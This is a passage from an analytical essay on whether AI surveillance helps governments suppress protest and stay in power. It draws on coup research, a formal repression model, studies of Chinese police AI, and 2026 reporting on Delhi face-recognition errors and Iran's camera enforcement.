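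Thousands of protesters in Nepal used Discord, a chat app made for gamers, to debate who should lead the interim government. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office on 12 September 2025 and called an election for March 2026. Not all the protesters were satisfied. Goat's *Can Gen Z uprisings succeed where other protest movements failed?* quotes a New York Times writer's view that Karki had "frozen out" the young people who started the protests. Movements in Madagascar and Morocco later used Discord too, according to CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups.

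Violence seems to have mattered more in Nepal than in Bangladesh. The peaceful march got the social media ban lifted, and the prime minister resigned while the capital was burning. Anger over the nineteen deaths might have forced him out within weeks anyway. In the terms used here, the revolt removed a government but left the regime mostly in place, since the next step was an election under the existing constitution.

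Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, conclude from these and similar cases that youth movements can be powerful but face severe repression and rarely resolve their grievances quickly. Having no leaders helps a movement spread but makes it harder to bargain over what comes next. A Harvard Kennedy School summary of their research adds that such protests do not fully embrace or enforce nonviolent discipline. The army's choice mattered in both countries. LSE's *Why do some Gen Z protests succeed and others fail?* (2025) finds that these movements won where governments were divided or vulnerable and lost where the security forces stayed united, as in Iran and Morocco.

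### What follows a coup

After three weeks of unrest in Madagascar in autumn 2025, soldiers sided with the protesters, forced the president to flee, and then took power themselves. The more often soldiers who seize power give it up, the more the public would lose if AI prevented coups.

The political scientists Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell studied coups between 1950 and 2008 and found that authoritarian states were more likely to move towards democracy after one. They argue that officers who have just seized power badly need recognition at home and abroad, and that promising elections is a quick way to get it. George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright disagreed in *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016). They found that coups against dictators were followed by a new dictatorship more often than by democracy, and that governments used more violence against their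 citizens afterwards.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dictatorship has a 3% chance of becoming a democracy in an ordinary year and a 15% chance in the year after a coup. The chance is five times as high after a coup, but 85 coups in 100 still don't lead to democracy in that year. Comparing coups with ordinary years therefore gives a more encouraging picture than counting what followed each coup. The coup may not have caused all of the increase, since soldiers often act when a regime is already in crisis and might have fallen anyway.

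Many coups don't change the regime. Geddes and colleagues found that military dictatorships lost their leader in 16% to 20% of years but collapsed in only about 13%, so officers often replaced one of their own and kept the regime in place. Failed coups can be worse than successful ones. After a failed attempt in Equatorial Guinea in 1969, President Francisco Macías Nguema suspended the constitution, ruled by decree and carried out a campaign of terror.

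Public pressure may explain why some coups turn out better. In Portugal in April 1974, junior officers overthrew a dictatorship, crowds came out to support them, and the country held free elections a year later. The officers who seized power in Mali in 2020 and Sudan in 2021 also promised elections. Mali's soldiers stayed in power, and Sudan's two rival forces went to war in 2023. Sudan had some of the largest protests in Africa, so crowds did not guarantee a good outcome. But if AI stopped crowds and left coups possible, coup leaders would have less reason to keep their promises.

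Preventing military coups would also not stop sitting presidents from seizing more power. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders who extended their own rule by manipulating the system last longer than leaders who took power in a coup.

### Which routes AI would close

If AI stopped only armed revolt, most rulers would be little safer than before. Only 8% of armed campaigns have succeeded since 2010, and assassins removed 7% of the leaders in Svolik's table, in some cases without changing the regime. Armed revolt has also been bloody, and Geddes and colleagues found that it makes democracy less likely.

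Armed rebellion has sometimes been the only way left to remove a ruler, though. Syrians began with peaceful protests in 2011, and Bashar al-Asad responded with the army and later with chemical weapons. Armed rebels finally overthrew him in December 2024, after hundreds of thousands of people had died. Such cases are a small part of the record, but they involve some of the worst governments. AI that prevented rebellion without restraining the state's own violence would have kept Asad in power.

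Preventing coups would end what used to be the main way rulers lost office. But coups now account for a much smaller share of removals and often lead to another dictatorship, so preventing them would do less harm than Svolik's table suggests. In countries with elected governments, it would mostly do good.

AI that stopped people from gathering would have a much larger effect. Revolts removed 24% of the dictators in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data who had ruled for twenty years or more. If AI had prevented those revolts, and those leaders had left office in the same ways and proportions as the others, the share who died in office would have risen from 31% to 41%. If it had also prevented coups, the share would have been 47%. This calculation probably understates the change, because it assumes that fear of crowds played no part in the other departures.

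Crowds also help enforce elections. In Serbia in 2000, Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost, and gave way only after hundreds of thousands of people converged on Belgrade and the police declined to fire on them. Some protesters stormed and burned the parliament, but most did nothing violent. Filipinos had enforced an election result against Marcos in much the same way. A government that could keep people from assembling would have less to fear from announcing a false result.

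## Whether AI surveillance reduces unrest

Keeping people from assembling usually takes a lot of police, working in public view. Rulers can use surveillance to do it more quietly, because officers can visit a few organisers beforehand instead of facing a crowd. Researchers have tested whether this works, mostly with pre-2021 data on China and other dictatorships.

The tests measure different outcomes. Protests in a city can decline without making the national government any safer, since many protesters want their unpaid wages or a cleaner river, not a new regime. A regime can also last longer for reasons unrelated to protest. And people can end up worse governed even where there was never any unrest, for instance if officials who can now identify their critics stop spending money to keep everyone else content.

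### When both sides get better tools

Phones and social media help people organise and help the police watch them. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a model to see which side gains when technology makes both activities easier.

The ruler chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and at the same time an opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. The ruler stops the group before it has organised with probability S(r). If the ruler fails, the group brings the government down with probability G(p), so the overall chance that the government falls is [1 − S(r)]G(p).

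Staying in power is worth 1 to the ruler, and the ruler's removal is worth 1 to the opposition. The ruler's payoff is

1 − G(p)[1 − S(r)] − Cg(r, t)

and the opposition's is

G(p)[1 − S(r)] − Co(p, t).

Cg and Co are the costs of each side's effort, and t is the level of technology. As t rises, the cost of extra effort falls for both sides.

A ruler who expects the opposition to organise more will repress more, because failing to stop it would be more dangerous. But the opposition organises less when it expects more repression, since the police will probably stop it anyway.

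Preventive repression always rises with technology. If technology improved and repression did not rise, organising would be easier and no riskier, so the opposition would do more of it. The ruler would then face a greater danger and be able to repress more easily, and so would repress more. The same reasoning applies to a technology that helps only the opposition, such as a new messaging app.

More repression makes the opposition less likely to organise, but easier organising may make any group that gets past the repression more dangerous. The government could therefore become more or less likely to fall, depending on which effect is larger.

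### A worked example

Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with simple functions. Let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, so that each side's effort is also its chance of success, and let the costs be r²/2t and p²/2t. The ruler's best choice is then r = tp, and the opposition's is p = t(1 − r). Solving the two together gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), and the chance that the government falls is

t/(1 + t²)².

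| Technology (t) | Chance that the ruler stops the group early | Chance that a group which gets through wins | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Better technology endangers the ruler at first. The risk peaks when t is about 0.58, then declines because repression has become so effective that organising is hardly worth the effort. Whether technology appears to liberate people or repress them therefore depends on which stage someone observes.

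The table also quantifies the problem of movements missing from civil resistance data. Between t = 0.5 and t = 1, the success rate of organised groups rises from 40% to 50%, yet the government becomes safer because it stops many more groups early.

The ruler gains more clearly when only the police's tools improve. If the opposition's cost stays at p²/2, the chance of a fall is 1/(1 + t)². A fourfold improvement in the police's tools, from t = 1 to t = 4, reduces it from 0.25 to 0.04. If courts or laws offset that improvement by making preventive repression harder, the chance would return to 0.25. Dragu and Lupu similarly suggest that effective legal limits would reduce preventive repression and allow more dissent.

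When the opposition's tools alone improve fourfold, the ruler's chance of falling also drops, from 0.25 to 0.16, because the ruler represses much more. But the ruler's spending on repression rises from 0.125 to 0.32, which outweighs the extra safety. Dragu and Lupu therefore expect rulers to block technology that helps only the opposition and welcome technology that helps only the police. Face recognition is an example of the second kind, since protesters have little use for it.

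No one can place a real country on this curve, because t has no unit. The model also assumes that repression can only make a ruler safer. It leaves out the danger Anastasopoulos and Lian emphasise in their calibration dilemma, that the police might turn innocent people into opponents.

*State surveillance and collective dissent* (Nandong) presents a model with a result less favorable to rulers, in which a government that knows little about its citizens must decide whether to repress them. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can frighten them into silence. But when they also have public information about the situation, surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate and a stronger reason to act. We therefore cannot determine from theory alone whether surveillance reduces unrest.

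### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The most detailed test is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studies China's prefectures, the administrative areas between a province and a county. It measures unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted by computer from news reports. The sample has 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, including demands and threats as well as protests.

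To measure AI procurement, the researchers searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with any of 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 of the matching contracts. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something typically varies, purchases of police AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it, not preparing for it.

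Something else could have caused both, such as rapid growth that brought land disputes and larger police budgets. To address this, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that arose because of the weather. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 measures, including rain, thunder and visibility, that best predicted local unrest. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, and most of the useful combinations also included whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. When people in several places are ready to protest, a thunderstorm may help determine which of them do.

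Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the procedure splits the data at random, and the estimate depends on the split. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 different random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the first evidence that AI lets a government police its people with fewer officers. However, it concerns only new hires, and officers still made the arrests.

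### Whether the purchases worked

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures where the police already owned more AI. A direct comparison of prefectures would have been misleading, because police bought AI where they already had trouble.

Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the software mattered.

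The researchers also checked AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, and found that it did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather on unrest. The weather's effect also did not depend on how much unrest a prefecture had recently had, so the result probably does not come from local authorities generally getting tougher after a protest.

This evidence is better than the evidence for most claims about surveillance, but the estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, a result this strong would appear by chance 5% to 10% of the time if AI had no effect. Adjusting for differences in population made the result somewhat stronger.

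It also concerns surges in unrest, not its usual level. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost exactly as much unrest as others, and those with more AI and cameras together had more. The police bought this equipment in response to unrest, so the pattern does not mean that the equipment provoked people. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the study how much AI reduced unrest overall.

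### Weather, censorship and travel

Mellon's objection to studies that use the weather is fairly strong here. For example, a storm may do less damage in a rich place, and rich places can afford more police AI. Beraja and colleagues allowed richer prefectures to change differently over time, but their main comparison did not allow the weather to have a smaller effect there. The result for AI bought by banks and hospitals is partly reassuring, since rich places presumably buy more of that too.

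Timing creates a similar problem, because police acquired more AI while the government was becoming more repressive in other ways. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how China's leaders tightened censorship and their control of civil society between late 2012 and 2020. If those measures made people less willing to protest regardless of the weather, the method could attribute some of the measures' effect to AI.

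News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that they found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in how sensitive they are. They also found similar numbers of events in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. But police who find a gathering early may also be able to keep reporters away, in which case AI would reduce recorded unrest more than actual unrest.

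Local results may also differ from the national effect. People who dare not protest in a closely watched city may travel to another, and the comparison would then overstate the national reduction in unrest because it leaves out the increase elsewhere. It could also understate the reduction if the arrest of an organiser in one city discourages people in the next.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI entrenches the Chinese regime, but they did not measure how secure the regime was. They also say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Dragu and Lupu note in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* that most Chinese protests involve dozens or a few hundred people complaining about local officials. Preventing such a protest may do little for the national leadership, and may even hurt it by hiding an official's misconduct. Beraja and colleagues' data also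 end before the blank-paper protests of 2022, which had national demands and took place under far heavier surveillance than most of the protests in their study.

The researchers also found that companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses, and were more likely to start exporting. This finding has more to do with entrenchment because, unlike a nineteenth-century king who hired more cavalry, a government that buys AI to control protest may be paying for the development of better AI. It can then buy that AI, and its suppliers can sell it to other rulers.

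### Protest across dictatorships

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) studied dictatorships beyond China in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*. They combined experts' ratings of six government practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and setting up state-controlled alternatives to popular platforms. They then compared each dictatorship with itself in other years between 2001 and 2017.

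When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so this is a relative reduction of up to a tenth. The number of protests also fell, by roughly 6% to 10%.

Cambodia shows how this might happen. After a fraudulent election in 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province, created a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online, and took more control over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so it is hard to say how much the digital measures contributed to the decline.

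It is also hard to tell how much surveillance has reduced unrest in Egypt. Dragu and Lupu observe that in the decade before they wrote, no movement there resembled the one that overthrew Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and they suggest that digital surveillance may be part of the reason. But in August 2013, Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of people in a single day while clearing a protest camp in Cairo. The memory of those killings could have deterred people from protesting in the following years, even without digital surveillance.

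Frantz and colleagues allowed for each regime's technical capacity and for how much its citizens used online media. But the experts who rated each country may have been more likely to assume that its government was watching closely if they knew the country was quiet. The index is also a poor measure of AI use. A government can score highly by switching off the internet, which requires no AI, and none of the six ratings covers cameras or face recognition. The findings are therefore better evidence that controlling communication reduces protest than that AI adds to the effect.

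### How long regimes last

Mass protests now bring down more dictatorships than coups do, so fewer protests might help regimes last longer. Frantz and colleagues found that about 3.7% of dictatorships collapsed in an average year between 2001 and 2017, and that regimes scoring one unit higher for digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-unit increase would raise a typical regime's chance of surviving ten years from about 69% to 78%.

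Digital repression probably did not cause the whole difference in collapse risk between regimes. When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, more digital repression had no detectable effect on its risk of collapse. The difference between regimes was also no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. One explanation is that strong regimes are able to use more digital repression and would have survived anyway.

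The negative result is also weak, because only 41 regimes collapsed in those seventeen years, and a modest effect could easily go undetected with so few cases. It is fair to conclude that digital repression reduced protest somewhat, but nobody has shown that it kept dictators in power.

Digital repression does not guarantee a government's survival. Tunisia's government had one of the three highest average scores for digital repression in the study, alongside North Korea and Turkmenistan, but it still fell in January 2011. Feldstein's *How Dictators Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders Choices* describes a new wave of repression that relies on targeted surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation, but these methods have failed elsewhere too. Sudan's government blocked social media when protests broke out in December 2018, and four months later the army removed President Omar al-Bashir.

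According to Democracy Digest, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright calculated in a widely circulated finding that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years since then. They present this as a sign that dictators have learned to use new technology. But their data ended in 2017, so a regime that had lasted 25 years by then must have come to power by 1992, before it could have had such tools. The average is longer partly because many weaker dictatorships had collapsed at the end of the Cold War and were no longer counted after 2000.

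### More state violence

When the police can stop protests early, they might have less reason to shoot protesters. Dragu and Lupu suggest that this could partly explain why killings and torture by governments have declined worldwide. If so, the decline is less encouraging than it looks, because some governments may have stopped killing protesters only because they now prevent people from protesting.

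Frantz and colleagues found the opposite pattern within dictatorships. Torture and political killings by the state tended to increase when a regime increased its digital repression. They think surveillance makes violence less risky for a government, because it can hurt the opponents it has identified without enraging everybody else. They cite research on Syria, where the government targeted opponents more precisely in places where it could monitor the internet and used more indiscriminate violence where it could not. In Egypt, the authorities installed spyware on dissidents' phones and used what they learned to arrest at least 33 people.

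The two accounts are compatible if surveillance makes massacres rarer and the torture of known opponents more common. The evidence that surveillance increases torture has a weakness, because a government that feels threatened may increase both in the same year without either causing the other. Frantz and colleagues looked for signs that violence led to digital repression and found none, but a hidden common cause would be harder to detect.

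Surveillance may reduce protest while increasing political violence by the state. For example, a government could report fewer riots each year while more of its opponents die in custody.

### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that dictators cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied, since both keep quiet. A dictator can still isolate the determined opponents by providing clinics, schools and pensions that keep everyone else content. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper than paying for these services.

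Xu in effect adds targeted arrests to the elite's choices in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and predicts that rulers who get better information will use these arrests in place of transfers.

Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the authorities introduced in phases. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, internet monitoring tools, and terminals that recorded identity cards at hotels, internet cafés and stations. The system could check these records against a list of people the police considered a risk. If a petitioner on the list bought a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

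About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the counties of each group. After 2005, counties in the first group spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have if their spending had followed the same trend as the second group's. With a second method, which adjusted for each county's spending in the previous year, the difference was 3.6%. The true effect probably lies between the two. These figures exclude the cost of the system itself, most of which the central government paid.

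Welfare spending still grew in the counties with the completed system, but it ended up about 31 million yuan per county below what Xu would have expected without the system, while security spending was about 29 million yuan above. Spending on agriculture was about 10 million yuan lower than expected, and education showed no clear change. The combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture was considerably larger than the extra security spending, so moving money to security could explain only part of it.

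In the second phase, the authorities installed networks of street cameras, starting in about 660 pilot counties. Those counties detained roughly 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have, nearly doubling the number, since the average county detained only 0.13. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, but could not test either explanation.

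The findings on arrests and security spending are more convincing than those on public services in the second phase. For public services, Xu relied partly on farm output as a proxy for local government spending on agriculture. Grain production grew about 5% less in the counties with cameras, but towns expanding quickly onto farmland might have had both more cameras and less grain. The number of hospital beds, a more direct measure, grew 2.4% less, and the numbers of welfare centres and schoolchildren did not clearly change.

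The first phase has a different weakness. The ministry gave awards to the 40 prefectures for their work on the project, which suggests that their police were unusually capable or ambitious and might have won larger budgets even without it. Xu partly answers this by showing that spending in the two groups followed similar trends before 2005.

Xu found that, on average, Chinese counties with better surveillance made more arrests and increased welfare more slowly. This is evidence against the hope that a government able to read its citizens' messages would make concessions without waiting for a riot, though Chinese officials may sometimes have done so. The people harmed included many who had never opposed anyone, such as pensioners whose payments rose by less than they might have.

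Xu did not measure protests, so the study cannot show that the arrests prevented unrest. In the database of political prisoners, 82% of the arrests concerned association, speech or spreading information. These activities can help people organise a protest, as Xu points out, but they are also routine for an unarmed opposition.

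## How police have used AI against protest in India, Iran, Russia and Hungary

Most of the research on digital repression covers countries whose voters cannot remove the government. More recently, India and Hungary, whose governments can lose elections, have used face recognition against protesters or threatened to. Iran and Russia have used it too. It is hard to tell how much the technology mattered in any of these countries, because police combined it with older methods, such as shutting the metro, that could also have made a protest fail.

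### Face matching at Jantar Mantar

In May 2026 about 2.2 million people sat India's medical school entrance exam for some 130,000 places. Days later the authorities found that the exam paper had probably leaked, and they voided the results. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes how angry students turned to the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), which had begun as an internet joke about the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party after the chief justice compared jobless young people to cockroaches. In June tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar to demand that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign.

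Inzamam and Kar, who reported from the site, describe a surveillance tower at the centre of the protest, drones overhead and police photographers in the crowd. A van called Ikshana stood near the entrance, with eight cameras and software that compared faces with police databases in real time. By 24 July, police had face-recognition units at the main entrances and exits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Police Deploys Facial Recognition System at Jantar Mantar Protest Site* (2026). Officers also wrote down the Instagram handles of people who arrived. Geo News' *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes an inspector explaining that police wanted to keep out anyone with a criminal background.

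None of this emptied the site, even though police also used tear gas, pellet guns, electric shock devices and long bamboo sticks. Police were most brutal on 20 July, when protesters marched towards parliament. The protest ended on 26 July, after Pradhan resigned.

Face matching probably did little to keep people away, because thousands were already there when police began to use it heavily. People in a crowd that large could reasonably expect that the police would not come for everybody. Some protesters were still frightened. William Tharien, a 19-year-old who had sat the exam, told Inzamam and Kar that he "always felt watched" and that he had seen officers at a metro station pick students out of footage by their bags or masks. Nobody knows how many other people stayed at home out of fear.

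### Prisoners in the crowd

Delhi's police told the Supreme Court that between 20 and 26 July their software had identified 2,873 people at the protest who had criminal records. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that the police also said the system does not keep profiles of peaceful protesters without a record, and holds details only of people accused of serious offences. The claim about serious offences is hard to check because the list they gave the court puts 1,884 of the 2,873 people, about two-thirds, under "other" laws.

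The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) reports that The Indian Express then checked the names of 205 people accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or sexual offences against children. According to the records, at least 25 of them were in jail when the software placed them at Jantar Mantar. Seventeen were in jail on murder charges, and one was allegedly a gang's sharpshooter.

So at least 12% of the matches that the reporters checked (25 of 205) were wrong, unless the prison records were wrong. The real error rate was probably higher, because this check only catches a false match when the person on file was in jail. Suppose the software confused protesters with people on file at random. If half of the people on file for such crimes were in jail, it would have made about 50 false matches to produce the 25 impossible ones, or a quarter of the 205. If only a quarter were in jail, it would have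 made about 100 false matches, or nearly half. Both jail shares are guesses, and Delhi's police have published no error rate that would replace them.

Twenty-one of the 25 impossible matches came on 25 July. Police may have scanned more people that day or lowered the threshold for a match.

Police said they would verify each person in the field before acting on a match. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports that in early September the Supreme Court quashed the criminal cases arising from the protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873.

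### Before 10 October

In the autumn the CJP and opposition parties accused the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, of allowing irregularities in the electoral rolls and demanded that he resign. Police blocked a march on Jantar Mantar on 2 October by detaining about 1,000 people, as Hindustan Times' *1,000 detained as Delhi cops thwart Jantar Mantar protest against Gyanesh Kumar* (2026) reports. The CJP called a larger protest for 10 October.

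This time the police started days in advance. *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing largely on The Hindu, an Indian daily. Intelligence units monitored at least 200 WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram groups used by students, farmers and civil rights organisations. From these they listed about 500 people as organisers, and they put roughly 100 independent reporters on a separate watchlist. Officers then phoned people or visited their homes to warn them against travelling to central Delhi. Sinha is a critic of the police and the article is an opinion piece, but other reports describe the same campaign. *How police are trying to stop protesters from reaching Delhi* (Mehrotra and Rout, 2026) collects accounts from Delhi and four other states of warnings, calls to families and detentions.

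Police also reused the face matches from July. The Pioneer's *Police step up watch ahead of October 10 protest* (2026) reports that station chiefs had orders to watch about 2,800 people whom the software had identified as having alleged criminal pasts, and to find out whether any were heading for the October 10 protest. Judging by the number, this seems to be the list police had given the Supreme Court. If so, at least 25 of the people on it had been in prison during the July protest.

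Each false match in July left the real protester unidentified and put suspicion on someone who may never have been near Jantar Mantar. Reusing the list sent officers after the wrongly matched person. Babu found a similar problem in Tamil Nadu's police database.

Much of the other preparation needed no AI. Police checked bus bookings to learn who was hiring vehicles and where they were going. They asked college heads to keep students away from the protest, and landlords in student districts to talk their tenants out of going. Hindustan Times' *Deployment, detention, surveillance* (2026) quotes officers as saying they had gone through hotel registers. Police also detained 30 to 40 people with criminal records, according to Business Standard's *Delhi Police detains 30-40 people with criminal records before CJP protest* (2026).

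### The protest that could not find a place to meet

On 10 October about 35,000 security personnel held central Delhi. The authorities closed 45 metro stations, suspended trains from outside the city and blocked mobile internet. Police detained the CJP's three best-known leaders, including its founder, Abhijeet Dipke, on a plane at Delhi airport. They also took other activists off trains hundreds of kilometres away.

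Protesters never assembled at Jantar Mantar. The Pioneer describes small groups wandering between junctions, shouting slogans and trying to find one another before officers reached them. A student union president announced a new meeting place at a market across the city, and police detained her too. One protester who had been at Jantar Mantar in July complained that social media posts were now the only way to learn where to go, and that even a few people together risked immediate detention.

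Reports differ on how many people police detained. The Hindu reported over 5,000, the figure Sinha uses, while The Pioneer reported at least 7,000 by 5 p.m. They may have counted at different times or included different areas. Both figures are close to the total turnout police had expected. Before the protest, webindia123's *Delhi Police expects around 7,000 protesters on October 10* (2026) cited sources who said that about 7,000 people would come and that police had set up six large detention centres.

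Even if police had detained all 500 listed organisers and all 2,873 people from the July list, at least 1,600 of the 5,000 detainees would have been on neither list. The actual share of unlisted detainees was probably much larger. The police used lists to reach leaders early, then picked up nearly anyone who tried to attend. A government willing to hold thousands of people for a day need not worry much about false positives.

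The police also deployed about five officers for every protester they expected. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI, but Delhi's police used surveillance and manpower together.

### How much of this was AI

July and October allow a rough comparison. In July, police had face matching, drones and cameras but let people settle at the site, and the minister resigned. In October, police added barricades, station closures and mass detention, and the crowd never formed. If police had lost every camera and every list on the morning of 10 October but kept the 35,000 officers and the closures, most protesters would still have failed to reach Jantar Mantar. If police had kept only the cameras and lists, they would have faced something like the July protest again.

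The comparison is imperfect because the government had learned from July and the issue was different. It also leaves out people who stayed home because of a phone call, and monitoring made those calls possible. But a few dozen officers could read 200 messaging groups, and the published accounts do not show how much of the reading was done by software. Police hardly needed software to recognise Dipke, who was famous by then. The best-documented use of AI in Delhi is face matching, which was visibly prone to error and played a minor part in October.

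In October 2026 the police used people's messages to act beforehand, whereas in earlier cases, such as the investigation of the 2020 Delhi riots, they had collected messages afterwards to build prosecutions. Sinha regards this as the important change since July, when the state had relied on network shutdowns and other blunt reactions.

It also made the day look more peaceful. The Pioneer reported that, unlike in July, police used no force on 10 October and nobody reported violence. There were clearly fewer injuries than in July, but people were also much less able to hold a protest.

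### What has happened since

The protests continued but became much smaller. On 11 October, with the metro running again, groups gathered at different times and places around the centre, and police detained more than 200 people. *CJP protest* (Jha, 2026) describes officers dragging some of them along the road, so the previous day's restraint had limits. A magistrate released Dipke and the two other leaders that morning on condition that they keep the peace for a year. *Jantar Mantar 2.0* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the arrests continued despite a Supreme Court order against illegal detentions.

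On 16 October, police again detained Dipke before a protest where people planned to wave the national flag, but flash protests went ahead without him, according to Rediff's *Dipke, Neha detained; flash protests continue in Delhi* (2026). IANS's *Delhi Police arrest CJP's Abhijeet Dipke; to be produced before court* (2026) reports that police had formally arrested him by the next morning.

At the end of the month the opposition parties held a mock impeachment of Kumar. The New Indian Express' *Six charges, unanimous vote, trial for treason* (2026) reports that after about three hours of speeches they voted unanimously, by a show of hands, to remove him. A movement that had forced out a minister by camping in one place for weeks had turned into brief gatherings and a vote by politicians that had no legal force. That counts as success for the government, but it may not last, because the organisers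 are free or soon will be, and people will complain about the rolls again at the next election.

### Cameras and the dress code in Iran

Iran's government tried to use cameras to catch women who broke the law by not covering their hair, which is much easier to see than a plot. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, women across the country took off their headscarves in protest. Police suppressed the demonstrations but did not want more scenes of officers dragging women into vans, so they turned to cameras. From April 2023 they recorded unveiled women in cars, traced the number plates and sent the owners warnings by text message. Repeat offenders could lose their cars. Police said they had sent almost a million warnings and confiscated about 2,000 cars by mid-June.

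Enforcement failed even though the cameras only had to detect uncovered heads, which are plainly visible, and did not have to predict anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that women continued to assert their rights in public, and that the technology was failing to end the disobedience well before 2026.

The reason seems to have been the number of offenders. Sending a text message takes almost no effort, but somebody has to take away a car, store it and deal with the owner's family. If the police can follow up only one warning in 500, about the ratio of cars to messages in those two months, people who receive a warning soon notice that nothing usually happens. This differs from the calibration dilemma, in which the state cannot tell who its opponents are, because Iran's police often knew who they were but had too many to deal with.

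### The uprising of January 2026

At the end of December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their businesses as the currency collapsed. Within two weeks protests had spread to all 31 provinces, and millions of people took part in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. Street cameras did not prevent the protests. Many of the protesters had probably never done anything for a camera to detect before rising prices angered them all at the same time.

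On 8 January the government cut off the internet, and its forces began killing protesters in large numbers with live ammunition. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that foreign Shia militias took part. If so, the rulers may have doubted that enough of their own men would shoot.

Estimates of the dead differ tenfold:

- The Iranian government announced a total of 3,117, which included members of the security forces.
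- The Human Rights Activists News Agency, based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still examining thousands of other reports.
- Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand".

The blackout made it very difficult to count deaths independently, and the government had a strong incentive to report a low figure. Even so, its total is more than twice the UN's highest estimate for Bangladesh in 2024, where the army eventually refused to fire on protesters. Iran's forces did not refuse to fire, and the regime survived.

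The authorities detained tens of thousands of people, and surveillance footage of the crowds may have helped them find people to arrest afterwards. But no one has shown how many of the arrests depended on face matching, and the cameras probably did not decide the outcome. The internet shutdown even worked against the authorities, because a government that disconnects its citizens can no longer see much of what they write to one another.

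On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader for 36 years. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the regime survived both the uprising and his father's death. In Svolik's records foreign intervention is the rarest way for a dictator to fall, and domestic surveillance offers little protection against it. Nobody can now tell what would have happened between the government and the survivors of the January uprising without the war.

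### Moscow's metro

Russia comes closest to using AI to stop protest without mass bloodshed. Moscow has more than 200,000 cameras, and its metro, which most protesters have to use, has cameras at the turnstiles.

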